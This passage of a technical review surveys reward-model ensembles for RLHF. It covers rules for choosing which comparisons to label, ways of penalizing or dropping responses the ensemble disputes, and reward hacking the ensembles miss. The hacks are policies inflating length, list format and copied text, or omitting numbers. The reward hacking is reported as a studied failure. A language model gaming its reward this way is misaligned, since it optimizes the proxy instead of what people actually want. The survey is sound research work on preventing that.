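Selecting the pair with the least confident average prediction uses the label on a near tie that all three ensemble members already predict. Selecting by highest variance instead sends labelers B and C, a pair on which the members disagree, with probabilities of 0.23, 0.86 and 0.99 that people prefer B. Mutual information would select the same pair.

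Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds come from problems in which a learner has to make good choices while still learning, so they concentrate on responses that might be the best. Response C qualifies only because member 1 ranks it first. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the principle behind upper confidence bounds as optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the data allow. The paper notes that optimism is harder to apply to preferences, because a label gives information about the difference between two rewards, not about either one alone. Choosing which response to compare with the promising one therefore matters as much as choosing the promising one.

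Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the amount of uncertainty about a pair is a poor guide unless the rule also considers whether that uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. Their rule scores each pair by subtracting the size of its estimated margin from the half-width of the margin's confidence interval. With one standard deviation as the half-width, the pair from an earlier example with margins of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 scores 3.2 − 6 = −2.8, while the disputed pair, with margins of 3, 3, 0, −3 and −3, scores 3 − 0 = 3. Ranking by margin variance would instead put the undisputed pair first, with a variance of 10 against 9.

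Zhao and Jun also prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based only on the width of the intervals. Suppose there are 100 unrelated types of pair, of which 99 have a true margin of 1 and one has a true margin of 0.1. Finding the winner in the close type takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 labels. The width-based rule spreads labels evenly over all the types, so it needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling the easy types after a few labels each and needs about 100 + 100 = 200. (These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.) The proof assumes no exact ties. If people were evenly split on one type, no number of labels would settle the winner, and the rule would keep returning to that type after settling the rest.

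### Results up to 2024

In 2017, Christiano and others used ensemble variance to choose which comparisons humans would label when training reward models for simulated robots and Atari games. Gleave and Irving report that this made better use of labels in about three quarters of the tasks, but the results varied a lot between tasks.

Gleave and Irving then tried a similar approach on language. They started with 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with the human labels hidden. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that a selection rule ranked highest. One rule favored comparisons where the ensemble's average prediction was least confident, and another favored those with the highest variance across ensemble members. The third, a form of Thompson sampling, chose the candidate to which a randomly drawn member gave the highest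 reward. Across five seeds, no rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. The result was the same after 1,024 labels and when they tested the models on summaries of news articles.

They suggest that the least confident average rule failed because it favors comparisons with noisy labels. For the other rules, they mainly blame the weak correlation between disagreement and error, though they say the comparisons in the pool may all have been about equally informative. Any rule had little room to improve accuracy, since a reward model of the same size trained on the full dataset matched human labels on only 61.8% of test comparisons.

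*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) and *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) were more positive, both reporting that active selection saved labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues used double Thompson sampling. Both groups built their ensembles from small heads on a frozen language model, so the ensemble members shared even more than Gleave and Irving's did. This makes it less likely that a shared pretrained model alone prevents useful selection.

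### Experiments from 2026

Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of rules for choosing which responses to compare. Their ensemble had 20 heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a rule selected two of the 30 responses, and the large language model Qwen 3 235B judged which was better by scoring both from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They trained an ordinary reward model and a policy on the resulting pairs, both from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2 and trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The policy gain below is the average improvement over the starting model on four benchmarks covering math, following instructions, truthfulness and open-ended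 answers.

| How the pair was chosen | Judge's average score, preferred response | Judge's average score, rejected response | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
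| Largest optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 4.9 | 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.5 | 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax is the rule closest to plain disagreement, since it picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest interval. It improved the policy only about a third as much as random selection did. Double Thompson sampling found good responses but usually paired them with each other, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. The two rules that paired a promising response with a poor one did far better, and policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

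The benefit for reward models is less certain. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each rule that uses the ensemble and chose the one with the best benchmark results, while random selection had no such settings. When they repeated the two gap-seeking rules with five seeds, the average reward model gains were +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 from random selection. The repeats may have used settings tuned for policies, however. The policy gains were +0.114 and +0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

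It is also unclear how much the ensemble's uncertainty contributed. Judging all 30 responses and then choosing the best and worst worked nearly as well without using uncertainty, although it requires many more judgments. Melikidze and colleagues did not test the natural control, pairing the responses with the highest and lowest mean scores and ignoring the spread. Without that control, their results are good evidence for choosing pairs with a large gap, but only weak evidence for choosing them by disagreement.

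Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, in which the current policy generates the responses for each round. Their selection rule kept the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then took the pairs with the largest margin in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. It did not use an ensemble. They tested the rule on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

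The selection rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The extra time matters a lot when a language model supplies the labels, but it would matter less if a person spent five minutes on each comparison.

Active selection helped in one unstable case. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. The standard deviation between runs was 15.9 points because some runs collapsed. With active selection, average accuracy barely changed and the standard deviation was 0.4 points. The differences between active and random selection were much smaller for two stronger models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B.

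*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty outside language modeling, on 12 simulated control tasks that included walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each reward model was a small network that learned from 60 comparisons, with labels computed from the true reward plus some randomness. Zhou and Biyik's own method keeps a probability distribution over 200 numbers that determine the network's weights, and updates it after every label. It can sample any number of networks from this distribution, whereas an ensemble has to train each of its members. The method took about a fifth as long as a five-member ensemble.

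Zhou and Biyik found that active selection did at least as well as random selection with all five methods when they selected comparisons by mutual information, but not when they selected by disagreement or by the entropy of the average prediction. Their method also did as well as or better than the others when it learned from random comparisons, so part of its advantage came from fitting the data better. The improvements largely disappeared in the final policies, which performed about equally well whichever active method had produced the reward model.

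Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the largest savings in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their algorithm, trained on fewer than 20,000 labels, matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. It updates a Gemma policy and its reward model as labels arrive, and it uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative comparisons. However, the ordinary RLHF baseline learned from a fixed dataset, and the new algorithm also adds a small positive amount to every reward signal, so the tenfold saving can't be attributed to the choice of comparisons alone. They also extrapolate that their algorithm with a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion.

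### Why the results conflict

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison isolates the cause. Comparing them can still rule out some simple explanations.

Gleave and Irving thought that their fixed pool might understate the value of selection, since newly generated pairs could be more informative than any in the pool. But Oh and colleagues generated new pairs in every round and still could not beat random selection. The range of quality among the candidates may matter more than whether they are new, because a selection rule can gain little when all the candidates are about equally good. Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from one policy, while Melikidze and colleagues used models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the resulting policies did substantially worse,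 but a pool of the five largest and five smallest was competitive with the full pool of 30.

The breadth of the task explains little about whether sending disputed comparisons to human labelers helps. Gleave and Irving suspected that summarization was too narrow a task to benefit, but Oh and colleagues found no benefit on much broader tasks either.

The effect of human labels is harder to judge. Christiano and others saw their gains in simple environments, with labels computed from the true reward, while Gleave and Irving saw none with people's labels on summaries. The more recent language experiments by Melikidze and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues both used model judges, and their results conflict, so using a model judge does not guarantee a gain. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with people on only 62.7% of comparisons in one test, so the method's savings may not carry over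 to human labelers. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels instead of simulated ones, none of their methods predicted the labels well, which they attribute to differences between annotators.

Better uncertainty estimates probably help, but they can depend on labels that someone else has already collected. Melikidze and colleagues needed only 5,000 to 10,000 new labels, but they started from one of the Skywork models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Their approach saves labeling for a developer who already has a strong reward model. In a specialized field where no such model exists, a developer may not be able to choose pairs nearly as well.

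Random selection is also a strong baseline. It covers the whole range of prompts without extra work and avoids the repetition that comes from always choosing the top of a ranking. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, random selection worked nearly as well as the best rules for training reward models. It also did much better relative to the other rules when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two similar training methods, but only with large datasets.

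The clearest reason the results conflict is that the researchers measured different things. Pairing the large Qwen model with the small one gave the best policy in the table and by far the worst reward model. DPO learns directly from the contrast within each pair, so it benefits from clear winners. A reward model also has to rank responses that are close in quality, and a dataset of obvious contrasts contains little information about those. Results from DPO may therefore not apply to reward models used in RLHF. Gleave and Irving did not train policies, and neither Melikidze and colleagues nor Oh and colleagues tested policies trained by RLHF on a reward model fitted to the selected labels. Asghari and colleagues included both reward model training and RLHF, but did not isolate the effect of selection.

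### How a labeling budget goes to waste

Even with a good ensemble, a rule can keep choosing comparisons whose labels improve the members very little, especially pairs that divide people. Ranking pairs by the least confident average is particularly prone to this, because a pair goes to the top when the members correctly predict 50%. Ranking by variance of the probabilities or by mutual information avoids near ties that the members have already learned, but not those they haven't. A developer can label a few pairs of each type first and stop labeling a type when its votes are clearly close to even. If 27 of 50 labels favor the formal answer over the chatty one, the true share is probably between 40% and 68%, and another thousand labels would mostly narrow that range.

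Near-duplicates are a problem because the members' scores do not change until the end of a round. If long, wrong answers are the most disputed type, they may fill the whole batch, even though the first few dozen labels would have resolved the disagreement. A simple remedy is to group the candidates by topic or embedding and limit the number taken from each group. The Bayesian linear head described earlier allows a more exact remedy, because its uncertainty depends on which pairs are in the training data but not on their labels. The developer can add each chosen pair to the matrix H immediately and recompute the uncertainty before choosing the next. In the earlier example, a pair in which one answer was longer but less accurate had a standard deviation of 1.41. Adding one such pair to the batch lowers the figure for the next to 0.82, and adding ten lowers it to 0.31, so other types of pair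 move up the ranking. Oh and colleagues name methods that add diversity as a promising alternative to their own rule, but they did not test any.

Disagreement can also be high because the responses are strange. InfoMax chose a disproportionate number of responses from small, old models. Melikidze and colleagues think this is because those models are erratic, sometimes giving good answers and often failing. Labelers then spend time deciding which of two bad answers is less bad, although a trained policy may never produce either. The developer could remove responses with a low average score, but this might also remove the responses most likely to cause reward hacking, which some members score highly and others don't. Removing only responses that every member scores poorly is safer. In the example with four responses, that rule drops the off-topic response D but keeps C, the long, wrong answer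 that member 1 scores above all the others.

None of these remedies catches errors that all the members share. The simplest protection is to also label some pairs chosen at random. With a budget of 5,000 labels, a developer might select 4,000 pairs by disagreement and 1,000 at random. About 100 of the random pairs would come from the tenth of all pairs with the lowest disagreement. If the ensemble is wrong on 8% of those, as Formenti and colleagues found for theirs, the random labels would reveal about eight confident errors that selecting by disagreement would have missed.

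The developer can also keep 500 of the random labels out of training as a fair test of the reward model, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points at 70% accuracy. The selected pairs wouldn't give a fair test because they are harder than average by design. Training on the other 500 random labels keeps the members from learning only from unusual comparisons. Gleave and Irving, Melikidze and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues did not test budgets that mix selected and random pairs, so the one-fifth random share is a guess. A developer could start with a larger share and reduce it only if selected labels improve accuracy on the held-out random pairs more than an equal number of random labels do.

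## Lowering the reward of disputed responses

Labeling takes time and money, and a policy can produce disputed responses faster than people can judge them. A developer can instead combine the ensemble members' scores so that disputed responses get a lower reward. In published tests, averaging the scores accounted for much of the improvement over a single reward model. Adding a penalty for disagreement helped in some RLHF runs but made little difference, or did slight harm, in others.

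### Rules for combining scores

Suppose five members, trained with the penalty that removes offsets, score three responses to the same prompt. P is a plain, adequate answer, and every member scores it 2. Q gets 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0. R is a bad answer that every member scores 5. (Variances and standard deviations in this section divide by the number of members.)

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice between P and Q |
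|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.6 | 5 | Q |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 5 | Q |
| Minimum | 2 | 0 | 5 | P |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2 | 0.86 | 5 | P |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 1.08 | 5 | P |
| Drop responses with a standard deviation above 1.5 | 2 | Dropped | 5 | P |

The median protects against extreme scores from one or two members, but it also ignores low scores from a minority that may indicate a real problem. It gives Q a 4 despite its two low scores.

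The minimum becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five members and 1.87 below it with twenty. A developer who subtracts k standard deviations instead can set the strictness directly, and Q falls below P once k exceeds 0.34. If the penalty is w times the variance, Q falls below P once w exceeds 0.20. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a value of w that suits one ensemble may be far too strong for another with larger margins.

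Every rule ranks R first. Its standard deviation is zero, so no choice of k or w would lower its reward.

### Where the combined score is used

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest combined score, so it makes no difference whether Q loses to P by one point or by ten. A developer who removes disputed responses before choosing needs a fallback, such as picking the response with the highest mean score, for prompts where every response is disputed.

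In RLHF, the combined score replaces r(x, y) in the objective, so its size matters too. The ideal policy weights each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ). Suppose λ is 1 and the starting policy is equally likely to produce P and Q. Training on the mean makes Q 1.8 times as likely as P, while training on the mean minus one standard deviation makes Q about a third as likely as P.

In RLHF, many developers now sample a group of responses to each prompt and raise the probability of those that score above the group's average. They can drop a disputed response by giving it the average reward of the others, which cancels its effect on the update. In a group of P, Q and R, the disputed response Q gets 3.5, so training makes R more likely and P less likely but has no direct effect on Q. A penalty would instead push the policy away from Q.

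### Tests with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a setup where the true reward could be measured. Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, both to label pairs of answers to about 46,000 instructions and to evaluate the results. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They used finetune ensembles of five members each and a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

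They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. When the ensemble members had 44 million parameters, all three rules raised the final gold reward over that of a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually led to reward hacking, where the gold reward fell as n grew, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

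In RLHF without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.01 to these methods prevented reward hacking without any notable loss of reward. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2 to prevent it, and this larger penalty lowered the final reward considerably.

Coste and colleagues also used the gold model to measure how often each ensemble's results beat those of a single reward model. The table gives the figures for noisy labels, with w = 0.5 for the variance penalty.

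| Member size | Best-of-n: mean | Best-of-n: minimum | Best-of-n: variance penalty | RLHF: mean | RLHF: minimum | RLHF: variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44M | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3B | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement, so the mean's margin above 50% is the gain from averaging, and any margin above the mean is the gain from penalizing disagreement. In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter members, averaging added 7.8 points and the variance penalty another 0.4. In RLHF with the smallest members, averaging added only 0.8 points and the penalty another 8.2. The 44-million-parameter RLHF results understate the difference between the rules because each rule was run with the KL weight that suited it best. For the mean, that was λ = 0.1, ten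 times the weight used for the other two.

The members' disagreement during RLHF suggests why the penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance among their rewards grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of w = 0.1. This is what one would expect if the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that a few members overrated.

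A higher gold reward did not guarantee accuracy. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with a single reward model named the right one and then repeated, in slightly different words, that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, although it is a short drive south.

### Tests with human preferences

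The penalty helped much less for summaries and dialogue, where Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences. The next table shows how often the best-of-n choice beat a response from the starting policy. The ensembles are pretrain ensembles, and the judge is again the largest T5 reward model.

| Task and member size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
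|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

In summarization, averaging the largest reward models added 4.7 points, and the penalty then took away 0.5. With the smallest reward models, averaging added 3.6 points and the penalty added another 1.0. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for small reward models. In dialogue, averaging alone did best at every size, and with the largest reward models the penalty erased about half of the gain from averaging.

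The penalty had no consistent effect in RLHF either. In dialogue with the smallest members and λ = 0.025, it raised the judge's reward from 0.04 to 0.24 for a finetune ensemble but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for a pretrain ensemble. For summaries with the largest members and λ = 0.01, it lowered the finetune ensemble's reward from 2.36 to 2.17 and barely changed the pretrain ensemble's, from 2.37 to 2.40. Eisenstein and colleagues tested only one penalty strength, k = 1, so a weaker penalty might have done better. Members with different pretraining seeds also disagree more, so subtracting one standard deviation is probably a larger penalty for pretrain ensembles.

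### Why the conclusions differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious rules practically eliminate reward hacking in best-of-n, and in RLHF when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The conclusions probably differ mainly because the labels came from different sources. In Coste and colleagues' simulated setup, one neural network made all the labels and also judged the results. Flipping labels at random adds noise but doesn't favor any kind of response, so it gives the ensemble members no common bias to learn. Human labels can contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every member can learn and a policy can then exaggerate.

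The two studies also used different sources for the responses in their preference data. Coste and colleagues used their starting policy to write the answers that the gold model compared, so the ensemble members learned from the kind of responses they would score first. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, a separate 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained for 20,000 steps at each KL weight, while most of the runs by Coste and colleagues lasted 3,000. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that measuring reward and KL divergence partway through a run can be misleading, because longer training might find a policy with a higher reward at the same divergence. But training length alone is unlikely to explain the different conclusions, because the ensembles' results remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended one test to 10,000 steps.

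The two groups' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both found that ensembles usually did better than single reward models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' RLHF runs with pretrain ensembles, pushing training further lowered the T5 judge's reward only when the ensemble members were the smallest size.

### A theory of cautious rewards

Several of these rules are special cases of one formula, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive by imagining an opponent who wants the reward to be low. For each response, the opponent decides how much weight to put on each member's score. Equal weights are free, and any other choice costs τ times its KL divergence from equal weights. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

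r̃ = minimum over weights q of [average score under q + τ · KL(q ‖ equal weights)] = −τ log(average of e^(−r/τ)).

For Q with τ = 1, the opponent puts 70% of the weight on the member that scored it 0, 26% on the member that scored it 1, and about 1.3% on each of the others. The weighted average is 0.41 and the penalty for unequal weights is 0.84, so the effective reward, which is their sum, is about 1.26.

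When τ is very large, the opponent cannot afford to move away from equal weights, and the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, the opponent can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it reduces exactly to

r̃ = mean − variance/(2τ),

which is the variance penalty with w = 1/(2τ). For other distributions, the penalty is an approximation that gets worse as τ shrinks. The next table applies both versions to Q.

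| τ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.44 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −12.6 |

At τ = 0.5, the variance penalty already gives Q a lower reward than any member did. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could justify a reward that low. They still recommend the penalty as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when τ is small, and a few members are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution.

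For simplicity, they also set τ equal to λ, the weight on the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune w separately. They note that τ and λ could differ. In practice, the resulting penalty looks far too strong. Coste and colleagues got good results with λ = 0.01 and penalty weights of 0.1 to 0.5, but at that λ the formula would set w to 50 and give Q a reward of −149. The theory is more useful for explaining what each rule assumes than for choosing w.

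The theory also doesn't show that a developer should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues use a standard probabilistic interpretation of RLHF to derive a second formula without an opponent. This formula, τ log(average of e^(r/τ)), has the opposite signs and raises Q's reward to 3.51 when τ = 1. Uncertainty can therefore count in a response's favor, as it does in some of the rules for choosing comparisons to label. The case for caution depends on expecting training to push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

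### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues make disputed rewards count for less without subtracting anything from them. Their method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), replaces the reward with

(r(x, y) − c(x)) / variance,

where r(x, y) is the ensemble's mean score and c(x) is an average reward for the prompt that gives more weight to responses with low variance. A response 2 points above c(x) with a variance of 4 gets 0.5, while one that is 1 point above it with a variance of 0.5 gets 2. Unlike a penalty, division never turns an above-average response into a below-average one. It also softens the reward of a disputed response that scores below average, which a penalty would lower further. P would need a minimum value for the variance, since its members agree exactly and the formula would divide by zero.

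The method comes from a proof about small policy updates. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the estimated rewards equal the true rewards plus normally distributed noise. They show that the update with the lowest risk of making the policy worse than it was at the start weights rewards by the inverse of the noise's covariance. RAPO approximates this update because the exact version is impractical for whole responses. The noise in the proof averages to zero, so the guarantee does not cover a response like R, which the whole ensemble overrates.

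The RAPO experiments used twenty reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B, and a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. With the tightest limit on how far training could move a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 policy, the estimated probability that it would end up with a lower true reward than the starting policy was 28% for ordinary RLHF, 27% with a variance penalty of w = 0.1, and 7% with RAPO. With the loosest limit, the figures were 64%, 62% and 5%. The differences between methods were smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, at 38%, 37% and 25% with the loosest limit, and almost disappeared with the tightest.

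These figures measure how often training failed and leave out how much the policy gained when it succeeded. The comparison is also incomplete because the language model runs used only one penalty weight. A stronger penalty did worse in simulations where Banerjee and colleagues knew the true rewards. The policy got worse in 16% to 19% of cases when they ignored uncertainty, at about the same rate with a penalty of w = 0.1, and in 20% to 33% of cases with w = 1. Those simulations drew the variances at random, so a disputed response was probably no worse on average than an undisputed one, and subtracting the variance mostly added more error.

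In a variant from *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) multiply each response's contribution to the KL penalty by the variance of its reward. The penalty for moving toward a response therefore grows with the ensemble members' disagreement about it. For each combination of policy and reward, they trained eighty policies this way and eighty in the ordinary way. The true rewards of the variance-aware policies consistently varied less from run to run. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may achieve higher rewards when the estimated rewards are close to the true ones.

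### Dropping disputed responses

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) studied dropping disputed answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on medical and scientific questions, with two language models from different companies as judges. The judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 against criteria written for that question. When their ratings of a medical answer differed by more than 1.2 points, the answer got the average reward of the remaining answers in its group of eight, so it had no effect on the update.

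On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, training with the average of two judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307. Training with each judge alone gave 0.296 and 0.338, so averaging did worse than using the better judge. This differs from the reward model results, perhaps because the two judges were not equally good to begin with. Dropping disputed answers raised the pair's score to 0.347. A second pair used a weighted average that favored whichever judge was more certain of its rating. That pair scored 0.330 without dropping disputed answers and 0.364 with dropping, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

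The evidence for dropping is weaker than these gains suggest, because the results varied irregularly with the threshold. The next table shows scores for the first pair on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Rating difference above which answers were dropped | Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None dropped | 0% | 0.314 |
| 1.4 points | 2% | 0.273 |
| 1.2 points | 5% | 0.330 |
| 1.0 points | 9% | 0.301 |
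| 0.6 points | 14% | 0.251 |

If dropping 5% of the answers helps, it is hard to see why dropping 2% should do more harm than dropping 9%. Differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The confidence intervals for these scores don't account for those differences, because they cover only the choice of test prompts. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues trained with five seeds. Their best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

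They also warn that dropping may remove cases where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses. A penalty would lower the reward in such cases. With reward models, Q could be an answer containing dangerous medical advice that only two of the five members have learned to recognize. Dropping Q would prevent training from reinforcing it but would not teach the policy to avoid it.

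### What caution costs

The two members that scored Q low may instead be the ones that are wrong. Q could be a good answer in an unusual form, such as a short dialogue that explains a legal term, and those two members may have seen few answers like it. In that case the mean and the median select the better response, while the minimum and the penalties reject it. The five scores would be the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these scores can distinguish the two cases.

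Disagreement tends to be higher on unfamiliar responses, so a penalty on it often works like a second KL penalty. The starting policy's usual responses may earn modest scores with little disagreement. To earn a higher reward, a new kind of response has to raise the mean by more than it raises the penalty. With k = 1, a response that raises the mean by 1 point and the standard deviation by 1.2 points gets a lower reward than the usual responses. If the penalty is strong enough, almost any change lowers the reward, and the policy stays close to the starting policy.

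Eisenstein and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In summarization, with a finetune ensemble of the largest reward models, subtracting one standard deviation lowered the judge's reward from 2.09 to 1.76 at λ = 0.03, and from 1.07 to 0.81 at λ = 0.1. The penalized policies may have shifted toward worse responses, or they may have shifted less overall. A smaller λ could have let them shift further, so neither result proves that the penalty was harmful.

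### Tuning the penalty

A developer should begin with the plain mean of the ensemble's scores, since it has no setting to tune and often provides most of the benefit. Any penalty for disagreement then has to improve on that mean, rather than on a single reward model. The developer also needs to center each model's scores before computing the penalty, or it will partly measure offsets between the models.

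Best-of-n sampling makes it easy to compare penalty strengths. Once every ensemble member has scored the candidates, the developer can rerank them with k = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 without running any model again. Two values of k will often select the same response, so people need to judge only the prompts where the selections differ. If k = 0 and k = 1 select different responses to 400 of 2,000 prompts, 400 blind comparisons will estimate which selection people prefer with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The ensemble's own scores can't replace these comparisons, because the response selected with each value of k always scores highest under that value.

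The best k for best-of-n may not be the best for RLHF, where Coste and colleagues found that the penalty mattered more. For RLHF, the developer can train a few policies with different values of k and λ, then compare those with similar KL divergence from the starting policy, rather than those with the same λ. The final judgments should again come from people, or at least from a model not trained on the same preference data.

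Coste and colleagues found that, in their setup, ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable penalty weights also worked well, so a developer whose results change sharply with small changes in k should suspect noise in the evaluation or a problem with the scores before searching for an exact optimum.

### When to label instead

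A penalty does not resolve the disagreement among the reward models. If a disputed response is better than the alternative, a policy trained with the penalty will keep avoiding responses like it until someone changes the rule or retrains the reward models. Human labels can settle whether the disputed response is better or worse. They are the better choice when people can agree on the answer, disputed responses of the same type are common, and those responses have mean scores high enough that the policy would gain a lot if they turned out to be good.

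Suppose 30% of the policy's responses are of Q's type. Penalizing all of them would affect nearly a third of the training because of a question that a few dozen comparisons might answer. If disputed responses are rare and have little in common, labeling one will reveal little about the others, and penalizing them takes less work than labeling them. A penalty is also useful when there isn't time to collect labels during a training run, or when judging a response requires an expert who isn't available.

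If people themselves are divided over Q, a penalty may suppress a style that many of them like. In that case, training the ensemble members on vote shares is the better remedy.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. They can apply a moderate penalty during a training run and save the prompts on which the mean and the penalized score choose different responses. People can then compare those two responses, such as P and Q, to test directly whether the penalty was right, and their labels can help retrain the members before the next run. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout training and left open whether ensembles would bring similar gains if developers regularly retrained them on new labels.

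## Finding errors that all the reward models share

Labeling disputed comparisons or lowering disputed rewards doesn't correct mistakes that every reward model in the ensemble makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes even with pretrain ensembles. Finding them requires evidence other than the ensemble's scores, such as counts of features in the policy's responses, deliberately edited responses or fresh human labels.

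### Reward hacks that the ensembles missed

Eisenstein and colleagues examined policies trained on the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models. At intervals during RLHF, they computed simple statistics on the policies' responses to held-out prompts. For dialogue and Reddit summaries, they computed the same statistics on the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data.

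| Task | What they measured | Preference data | Change during RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Share of answers in list format, found with a text-matching rule | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | Rose to about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length in characters | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Longest stretch of text shared with the post | Slightly longer in preferred summaries | Doubled |
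| News summaries, trained for factual consistency | Length | No preference data | Fell rapidly |
| News summaries, trained for factual consistency | How often summaries gave numbers | No preference data | Fell rapidly |

The Reddit policies exaggerated slight preferences in the data, and the news policies probably gained reward by leaving things out. It is harder to explain why the other policy learned to write lists. If 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, people must have chosen the list about half the time when only one answer was a list, so the labels contained little direct signal in favor of lists.

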